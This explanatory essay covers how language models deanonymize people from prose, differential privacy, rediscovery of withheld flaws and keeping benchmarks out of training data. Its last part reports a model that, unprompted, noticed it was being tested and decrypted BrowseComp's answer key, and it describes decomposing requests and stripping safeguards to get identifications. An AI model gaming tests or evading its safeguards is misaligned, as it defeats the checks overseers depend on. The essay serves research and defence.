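Older matching programs could use structured data such as voter rolls and film ratings, but not ordinary prose, in which people reveal much more about themselves. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use such prose to identify people in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. To avoid exposing anyone, they built tests whose answers they already knew.

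For one test, they found users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the models try to match the profiles to the accounts. For two more tests, they split each user's Reddit history into two parts and treated them as separate accounts. The models could name a match or decline to guess.

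Recall is the share of true matches that an attacker finds, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. An attacker who guesses only when confident has high precision but low recall. The baseline in the table is the method from the Netflix attack, adapted to each dataset.

| Test | Candidates | Models' recall at 90% precision | Models' recall at 99% precision | Baseline's recall at 99% precision |
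|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | About 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| One person's Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |
| One person's comments in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, for LinkedIn profiles with 1,000 candidate accounts. With 89 times as many candidates, recall at that precision fell to 55%, so a larger pool protects people only a little.

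The test with the one-year gap simulates what happens when someone abandons an account and later opens another. Because of the gap, the two halves didn't cover the same news, but people's jobs, cities and hobbies stayed mostly the same, and two-thirds of the users were still identifiable. The film test was much harder because the models were given only opinions about films, but recall still rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

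More capable models are better at identifying people. When Lermen and colleagues had the model reason for longer about each LinkedIn match, recall at 99% precision rose from 36% to 45%. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reran the Netflix attack with 1,000 candidates and only two slightly inaccurate ratings per person. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method, which specialists had designed for this dataset. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples.

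### What 68% recall means

Suppose an attacker tries to identify the owners of 10,000 accounts, all of whom have a match among the candidates. At 68% recall and 90% precision, the attacker identifies 6,800 people correctly, names the wrong person about 760 times and makes no guess for the remaining 2,440. A fraudster choosing targets for tailored scams can tolerate 760 mistakes, but a government looking for dissidents might arrest some of the people wrongly named. At 99% precision, using the figures for the one-year gap, the attacker would identify about 3,800 people correctly and 39 wrongly.

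In practice, many accounts have no match in the attacker's list. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 have a match, and the attacker wrongly names someone for 5% of the other 9,000. The attacker then makes 680 correct identifications and 526 wrong ones, so precision drops to 56%.

The attacker can compensate by guessing less often. Lermen and colleagues calculate that a simpler version of their attack would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to establish this, because the attack could reach that precision only if it wrongly named someone for about one unmatched account in a million, and they tested it on 5,000.

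It is also hard to check how well these attacks work on people who are trying to hide. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile probably takes less care than a whistleblower, and someone with two separate identities may discuss different things under each. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for such people. But they used models from 2025, and attackers now have better ones.

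### The interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted about how people use AI at work. They included 125 interviews with scientists, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched six of these interviews to specific publications, and Li confirmed the matches by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author.

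Soon afterwards, Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the interviews and judged that it had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. The scientists have not confirmed any of these matches, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how many are correct.

Some of the interviewees had doubted their own skills or criticised colleagues, so being identified could embarrass them. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and it described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Their agreement doesn't show that they understood the risk. In the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer told people that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many would take as a promise of anonymity.

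### Naming the author of an unsigned text

A text can identify its author without any matching profile, because a model may have learned how that person writes. Experts review papers for scientific journals and conferences anonymously, which lets them criticise powerful colleagues. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One co-author, who had helped run the conference, carried out this part of the study alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

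Given one review and no web access, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. An attacker can often use the model's reported confidence to tell which answers to trust. On recent public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

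Most people are less exposed than machine learning researchers, who publish a lot of the kind of text that AI companies train on. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of Reddit comments overall, but 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year and 2% for those with none. A patient who has never written online is therefore nearly safe from this attack, but an agent could still identify them by searching the web for the facts in their record.

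AI models are quickly getting better at this. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 17% of the same Reddit comments. Two models are too few to establish a rate of progress, but the difference between them shows that a safety test can go out of date within two months.

A paper's subject matter, like its writing style, can reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 new papers and, for each, asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. For 53% of the papers, one of the names was an author. When they gave it the full text and asked directly who had written it, the figure was 76%.

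Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, removed the names from signed peer reviews and had a program match each review to a paper that the reviewer had written. Because the reviews had been signed, they could check every answer. From a typical pool of 414 papers, the program's first choice was right 35% of the time with a cheap model and 56% with a stronger one, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A large conference has thousands of papers, which would make the task harder, but *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports results well above chance even with tens of thousands of candidate texts.

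Comparisons with people are less reliable. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) had an older open model pick a paper's author from five candidates, given the title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time and human researchers 11%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the human result probably reflects a small or unusual test. The more useful finding is that the model did about twice as well as chance.

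### How a safe release becomes unsafe

A published dataset stays the same while attackers' models and other sources of data improve. One interview Li examined described a project whose paper was probably still under review. Li could not match the interview to a publication, but once the paper appears, anyone may be able to make the match and identify the scientist.

Some genetic data published without names has already become identifiable. In many families, sons inherit both their father's surname and his Y chromosome. Hobbyists tracing their ancestry put surnames and Y-chromosome data into public databases. In 2013, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues used those databases to identify nearly 50 people whose genomes scientists had published without names. A donor who gave blood in the 1990s could not have foreseen those databases or stopped a distant cousin from adding to them.

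AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 unnamed users in 2006 and took them down within days, but copies survived. Twenty years later, Ko and colleagues gave an AI agent 40 of those histories, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned particular places, jobs or interests. The agent made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm from public sources. The histories included searches about illness, debt and family crises. Deleting old posts doesn't help much, because existing models may already have learned from them.

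Before releasing data, its owner can have the best available agents try to identify the people in it, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. If the agents succeed, the owner should not publish the data. If they fail, the owner has learned only that the models available that month couldn't identify people using the other data available then. If a hospital releases records that must stay private for 50 years, it needs a defence that doesn't depend on how capable the attacker is.

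### Redaction, grouping and rewriting

Redaction removes only the details that someone has recognised as identifying. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) masked the names of people and things in interview transcripts, then tried to identify the speakers. In a sample, 85% of the speakers were identified by at least one of their attackers. A single attacker would do worse, but a hospital that releases data has to expect many. Masking removes the name of a laboratory but leaves the description of an unusual experiment, which an AI agent can search for.

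Telling models to respect privacy doesn't solve this. With that instruction, some of the models that Wen and Li tested named nobody, but their searches still retrieved the right person for up to 62% of transcripts. Lermen explains in the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that attackers can split the work into tasks that look innocent on their own, such as summarising a profile. They can also use downloadable models and remove the safeguards.

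Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires every record in a table to have the same identifying attributes as at least k − 1 others. A hospital might make its table 5-anonymous by replacing birth dates with decades and postcodes with counties, so that at least five patients share each combination.

In a 5-anonymous table, each record shares identifying details, such as age range, sex and county, with at least four others. This prevents a simple match with a voter roll, but the table can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. If all five women in their forties from one county have the same cancer, a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. If a patient attended two hospitals and each published a 5-anonymous table, only one diagnosis may appear in both of the patient's groups, which can reveal it to someone who knows about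 both visits.

The hospital also has to guess which attributes an attacker might know. In 2022 Aloni Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three students in a k-anonymous dataset from the online course provider edX, and showed that thousands more might be vulnerable. Almost any detail in a genome or an interview could identify someone, and blurring every detail until five people looked alike would leave little worth studying.

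Language models can also rewrite a text to disguise its author. Wang and Luo paraphrased reviews into neutral academic English, and Desai and colleagues had a model make several kinds of text less recognisable.

| Text | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews that volunteers contributed | 41% | 15% |
| Reviews in Wang and Luo's test | 35% | 21% |
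| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting helps most when the author's style is the main clue. It hardly helps with research papers, because the rewritten version has to keep the ideas, and those can identify the author too. Wang and Luo didn't adapt their attack to rewritten text. A real attacker might, so the remaining risk could be higher than their figure. Rewriting is still worthwhile for someone making an anonymous complaint, but if the complaint describes an event that only three people witnessed, that detail can still narrow the search to those three.

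A hospital might instead train a model on its records and publish synthetic patients that the model generates. Although no synthetic patient is meant to correspond to a real one, the model can reproduce unusual records almost exactly, and patients with rare combinations of illnesses most need protection. Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso found in 2022 that synthetic data either left such people exposed or lost much of its usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which would happen. Synthetic data has a privacy guarantee only if the training method provides one.

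### Differential privacy

Publishing only totals and averages can still reveal information about individuals. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a sample of a person's DNA could tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. If everyone in the study had the same disease, this also revealed the person's diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health removed such averages from public view and did not restore open access to most of them until 2018.

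Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what is published. Imagine two versions of the hospital's data that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other leaves that patient out. A release method is differentially private, with a privacy loss of ε (epsilon), if for every set S of possible results

P(result is in S, with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(result is in S, without the patient),

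and the same holds with the two versions swapped. The number e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the patient makes no difference to the results, but neither does anyone else, so the release is useless. Small values of ε give strong protection.

The usual way to protect the people in a published count is to add random noise. Suppose 12 patients in a town have a rare illness. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by one, so the hospital adds noise that averages 1/ε in size. With ε = 1, it might publish 13. A reader can't tell whether the true number was 12, 13 or another nearby number, but can still see that the illness is rare.

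The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular person is in the data, or odds of 1 to 99. The release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, they become at most 2.718 to 99, or a chance of about 2.7%.

| ε | A 1% suspicion becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most | Noise in a count, 95% of the time |
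|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% | Up to 30 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | Up to 3 |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% | Up to 0.6 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% | Up to 0.3 |

These limits hold even if the neighbour knows every other patient's record, and they will still hold in 2106, whatever models and side data exist by then. Differential privacy's guarantee covers every method of attack, so Lermen and colleagues are wrong to argue that it doesn't account for attacks like theirs. They are right that k-anonymity doesn't, because it depends on guessing what attackers know. Differential privacy is hard to apply to prose, though, because an interview is entirely one person's data, and enough noise to hide that person would destroy the interview.

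The guarantee also covers only what people's own records reveal about them. If a study finds that a gene triples the risk of a disease, an insurer can raise its estimate for anyone known to carry the gene, including people who took no part. Relatives share much of their DNA, and five of them in the same dataset have a weaker joint guarantee of 5ε. With ε = 1, a 1% suspicion about the family could rise to 60%. Differential privacy doesn't protect secrets that aren't about people, such as the drug result, and it doesn't protect the original records from theft. The noise must also be truly unpredictable, because an attacker who can reproduce it can subtract it.

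Every release weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. If a hospital publishes one table a year at ε = 0.1, and each includes the same patient, the total reaches 8 after 80 years. Someone who started with a 1% suspicion about the patient could be at most 1.1% confident after the first table, but up to 97% confident after the last. More careful accounting gives a lower total in exchange for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, but the total still grows. The data's owner therefore has to set a lifetime maximum for ε and stop publishing when the total reaches it.

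### The dispute over the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census because it had concluded that its 2010 tables were unsafe. Its staff had used the published tables to reconstruct a list of individual people with their age, sex, race and ethnicity. By matching that list to commercial data, they correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

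Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that chance could explain much of this success. In a neighbourhood where almost everyone is white, an attacker can guess a resident's race without any reconstruction. The Bureau later replied with a stricter test on people who differed from most of their neighbours, for whom such guesses fail. It found that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy. That answers the objection for those people, though they are far fewer than 52 million.

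The noise distorted counts most in small areas. The Bureau published exact state totals but added noise to counts for smaller places, and the results showed 14 people living in a block made up entirely of a bend in the Chicago River. Legislatures use census blocks to draw electoral districts of equal population. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested an early version of the data and found that the noise made it impossible to meet that standard as courts usually interpret it. Alabama sued to stop the method, but in June 2021 a court refused to block it.

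The Bureau responded to the complaints by raising the total ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61, which reduced the noise. At 19.61, the formal guarantee allows a 1% suspicion to become near certainty. The actual protection is probably much better, because the Bureau divided the budget among many tables and the limit describes the worst case. But relying on that means judging what attackers can do in practice, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

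A hospital faces the same trade-off with less data. Noise of up to 3 hardly affects a national count of 40,000 diabetics, but it can turn a village's two cases into five or none. A small ε therefore works well for national and regional figures, but detailed village figures would be either inaccurate or poorly protected.

### Bringing researchers to the data

For genomes, interviews and detailed medical histories, the hospital can keep the data and let approved researchers analyse it on the hospital's machines. OpenSAFELY, a British system that opened in 2020, works this way with the records of 58 million patients in England. Researchers write programs using dummy data and never receive a copy of the real records. The system runs the programs on those records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

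Restricted access also suits data already online. Lermen recommends that websites limit how fast programs can collect users' posts and stop offering the posts for bulk download. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

These arrangements depend on trusting the people who run the system, since they can look at the records. A thief can also steal a researcher's login, and a series of approved results can reveal as much as a published table would, so the hospital should add noise to the results and count them against the same lifetime budget. The arrangements also make research slower and harder for outsiders to check. But if a new model can identify patients from results that looked safe the year before, the hospital can tighten its rules that day, and it will still have the original records.

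## Withholding facts that others can work out again

If a researcher's file contains patients' records and a drug result, restricting access to the file protects the records but not the result, which another laboratory can find without seeing the file.

A patient's name is an arbitrary secret. An attacker can't work it out by reasoning about the world, and has to get it from a person, a record or side data. Passwords, encryption keys and the names of confidential sources are also arbitrary secrets. The drug result is a discoverable secret, like a theorem, a flaw in a program or the principle behind a machine. The answer is the same for everyone, and anyone able enough can find it by studying the drug.

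Encrypting a discovery keeps it secret only until someone else repeats the work. Suppose five other laboratories study the drug, and each has a 10% chance of finding the result within a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 41%. If AI tools raise each laboratory's chance to 30%, the combined chance rises to 83%, even if the researcher's file is encrypted with a one-time pad.

### Public-key cryptography, found twice

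Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography before anyone published it, and the agency classified all of their work. James Ellis proposed the idea as early as 1970, according to the NSA. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* recounts that Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in 1973, and that Malcolm Williamson found a method closely related to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974.

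Diffie and Hellman published their key exchange in 1976 without knowing of GCHQ's work, and the inventors of RSA announced their method a year later. Classification had kept the key exchange from the public for about two years and RSA for about four. GCHQ's claim to have been first stayed secret until 1997, because outsiders could rediscover the mathematics but not the contents of the agency's files. Schneier judges that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery, so it probably gained little from its head start.

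Other head starts have lasted longer. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis well over a decade before academics did. Outsiders can't count the discoveries that remain secret because nobody has repeated them, so the known cases may make rediscovery look more certain than it is.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, started paying three physicists to design one using only unclassified information. They had just earned their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. The public version of the report on the project is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

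The physicists did not build a weapon. Besides a design, that requires special materials, which a country cannot obtain by reasoning and which other countries can guard. By the 1960s, controls on those materials were probably a better barrier than secrecy about the design.

The physicists also knew from the start that such weapons worked, so they knew the problem had a solution. AI agents can use similarly small hints. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a way to exploit a software flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the fix was public. An owner who announces a discovery but withholds the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026, therefore gives away part of the secret.

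### How often people find the same software flaw

Software companies have better figures on rediscovery because they record who reported each flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Rediscovery can also be quick. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

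Software flaws that people keep to themselves seem to last longer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of them each year. The estimate doesn't count people who find a flaw and tell nobody.

Such low rates made coordinated disclosure reasonable. Under this practice, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during those 90 days is 1.4%. If rediscovery became ten times as frequent, the chance would be 13.5%.

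In 2026 Linux kernel maintainers began to see duplicate security reports constantly. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that duplicates now arrived daily, "something that never happened before". Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with a language model as already public.

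Other evidence, however, suggests that separate searches often find different flaws. A contributor to the mailing list oss-security (2026) had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and had not heard of any duplicates. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three projects. Of the 121 issues that survived checking, all three models found one, two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

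Echo's figures are less reassuring for someone trying to keep a flaw secret. The three models made 143 discoveries in total, counting an issue once for each model that found it, and 43 of these (30%) were issues that at least one other model also found. Each model had, in effect, searched only once, whereas thousands of people may run a popular model on popular software.

Finding a particular flaw is harder than finding any flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. In 54 attempts, the models found the intended flaw six times, and five of those successes came from GPT-5.5. The methods section lists 2025 versions of the other two models, so their poor results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even so, some withheld flaws will probably stay secret much longer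 than others, and those most at risk of rediscovery are in public code that many people search with the same tool.

### Removing facts from what a model learns

AI developers sometimes withhold hazardous facts from a model by removing them from its training data. The model may still work out what is missing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements that gave the distance from "City 50337" to other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. None gave the city's real name. When later asked, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and what people eat there, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips, and worked out the definition of a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

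The models were unreliable, especially the weaker ones on complex tasks. The researchers had also made the problem easier by supplying thousands of hints about the same few facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are far weaker than the models of 2026, which have proved theorems that nobody had written down before.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone cause harm. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents and flagged the rest, which the strictest filter discarded. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and kept those it classified as harmless. This check took less than 1% of the computation used for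 training.

The researchers then used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because the people who download them can train them further. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, failed within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. That retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text is harder to get. The dataset and tests they relied on had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

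Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford described removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

Filtering training data does not help if the information is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it, and an AI agent with a search tool can fetch such a passage itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes the subject internally, largely stopped the models from using the passage. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

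Filtering is therefore most useful for facts that a model can neither look up nor derive, such as the unpublished results of an experiment. It helps less with conclusions that follow from textbooks the model has read, and this limitation will matter more as models get better at reasoning.

### What a few months of delay can achieve

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that secrecy about software flaws matters much less than it used to, because language models are now as good as almost any security researcher and anyone can run them. Attackers "can ask their own LLM" instead of waiting for an announcement. The same argument applies to other secrets that people can find by reasoning or by searching public material.

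Restricting access to the best models only briefly delays the rediscovery of withheld facts. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which developed working attacks on browser flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are about eight months behind the best models across twelve security benchmarks.

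Defenders can still do a lot in four to eight months, but many machines will remain exposed when attackers catch up. Lbath and colleagues found that, in one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Large organisations can then need more than six months to install the fix on 90% of their machines, so the whole process can take more than nine months.

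Some maintainers use the time much better than others. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose discovery was credited to AI. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of other software, who had fixed 165 of the flaws, or 5%. When maintainers are too busy to read the reports, secrecy does little for the people who use their software. Anthropic would do those users more good by supplying tested fixes or paying for help than by keeping the flaws secret for another month.

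So far, public records don't show attackers moving faster. For flaws that attackers went on to exploit, the median time from publication to a US government warning has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether this is because defenders are keeping up or because attackers aren't yet using these models widely.

### Deciding whether to withhold a fact

Anyone deciding whether to withhold a fact should ask who else could find it, how soon, and what will be fixed in the meantime. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

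| Secret | Who else could find it | How soon | What can be fixed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential source's name | Someone with the right records or side data | Possibly never | Nothing needs fixing |
| A flaw in popular public code | Anyone with a current AI model | Days to months | The code, if its maintainers have time |
| A weakness in a widely used cipher | Other AI companies and intelligence agencies | Months, if they haven't already | Future connections, but not recordings |
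| The drug result | Laboratories that can run similar trials | Probably years | Nothing |
| A dangerous design | Specialists, and later less skilled people with AI | Very uncertain | Controls on materials, and other defences |

The time until rediscovery is the hardest to estimate, and experience from before 2026 is a poor guide. In code that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025. A flaw that human inspectors have missed for a decade may therefore be found within a year.

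An owner can get a better estimate by giving a strong model only public information and seeing whether it finds the fact. The model should run on the owner's machines, because the question itself is a hint. If the model succeeds, the owner should assume that others soon will. If it fails, the owner should repeat the test whenever a much better model comes out.

A long delay in publishing the drug result would harm patients who could benefit from the drug, and nobody would use the time to fix anything. The researcher has good reason to keep the result secret while checking it, but should then publish it.

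## Keeping test answers and safety research out of future models' training data

A test for AI models works only while the models haven't seen it. Developers train models on text copied from the web, so test questions and answers posted online can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

A model that can solve 60% of the problems in some field should get about 300 right on a test of 500. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of them, it gets those plus about 240 of the other 400, and its score rises to about 68%. The error can matter more in a safety test, because a model that recognises the questions may give the answers its testers hope for and behave differently elsewhere. As *M-GATE* (2026) notes, testers can sometimes detect this contamination but cannot undo it, and the risk grows as a test ages.

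### How much models have already seen

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question word for word, along with the reference answer.

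The table gives results for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The last two columns cover all 20 tests in the study.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
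| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last. It could probably have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, so its real ability lies somewhere between its original and adjusted scores.

Grading rules can leak too. One task in a test of AI agents asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden program checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, though the task mentions none. Choral ranges are fairly standard, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. But the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that a Kimi K3.1 model kept applying such a rule even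 after they changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

Rewording questions is another way to look for memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Rewording 100 questions to be less direct lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new wording was harder to follow.

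### Whom each measure stops

Test owners have to guard against crawlers that copy every page they can reach, developers that want to keep tests out of their training data but may miss some, and agents that can search the web during a test.

| Measure | Careless crawler | Careful developer | Agent with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Doesn't stop it | Helps it exclude the file | Doesn't stop it |
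| Encrypted file with a public password | Stops it | Stops accidental training | May not stop it |
| Access on request | Stops it until a recipient reposts the file | Same | Same |
| Private test set | Stops it | Stops it, unless the questions pass through its servers | Stops it from finding the answers |
| Freshly written questions | Stops it until they go online | Protects models trained earlier | Stops it until someone posts the answers |
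| Retirement | Doesn't stop it | Removes the benefit of training on them | Removes the benefit of finding them |

A canary string is a unique marker in a document. Developers can search their training data for the marker and drop any file that contains it. They can also check whether a trained model can reproduce the marker, which would mean its training data included such a file. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, popularised the idea in 2022.

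Models keep reproducing that string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini's reliable recall of the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people also paste the string into blog posts about testing, and a model could have learned it from those.

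Google searches for the text of test questions, which also catches copies that have lost their canary string. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by the string itself. Doing so can catch files from tests that Google didn't think to search for, so a careful developer would use both methods. Neither method stops a developer from training on test questions to get a higher score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the string works only if the people training the model know about it and act on it.

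### The model that decrypted its answers

If a file is encrypted, an ordinary crawler collects only scrambled text. A login page also stops crawlers that don't try to get past it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's crawler skips pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. But a test that anyone may run has to give every tester a way to open the file, and an AI agent with web access may find whatever a tester can find.

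That weakness matters for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers an agent has to find online. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the model, without being told to, worked out during the test that it was being evaluated, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the summary alone would be weak evidence.

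A correction from Anthropic, dated 6 March 2026, confirms part of the OECD's account. It reports that a better check for cheating flagged 11 "unintended solutions" from a set-up in which several copies of the model worked together. The company blocked the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction doesn't mention decryption or explain the 11 cases, but it refers readers to a separate post about the model's awareness of being tested on BrowseComp, which fits that account.

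The effect on the score was tiny, but the case matters to owners who have treated a public password as protection, because the model got past it without being told to.

Agents more often find answers that people have posted openly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on six sets of medical questions. In the worst affected set, which contains old exam questions, one agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got 98% of those right. In a newer set, the same agent found answers to only about 1%. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding answers this way raised scores by up to 4%. Testers can reduce the problem by reading the agent's search history and blocking pages that contain answers, but they can block only the copies they know about.

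### Private, fresh and retired questions

An owner can choose to share the test only with people who promise not to repost it, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely. If 50 groups hold the file and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 64%.

A private test set avoids this because the owner runs the test and releases only the scores and perhaps a few sample questions. *M-GATE*, a test of language skills, works this way. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad ones. If the developer won't release the model itself, the owner also has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them or train on them.

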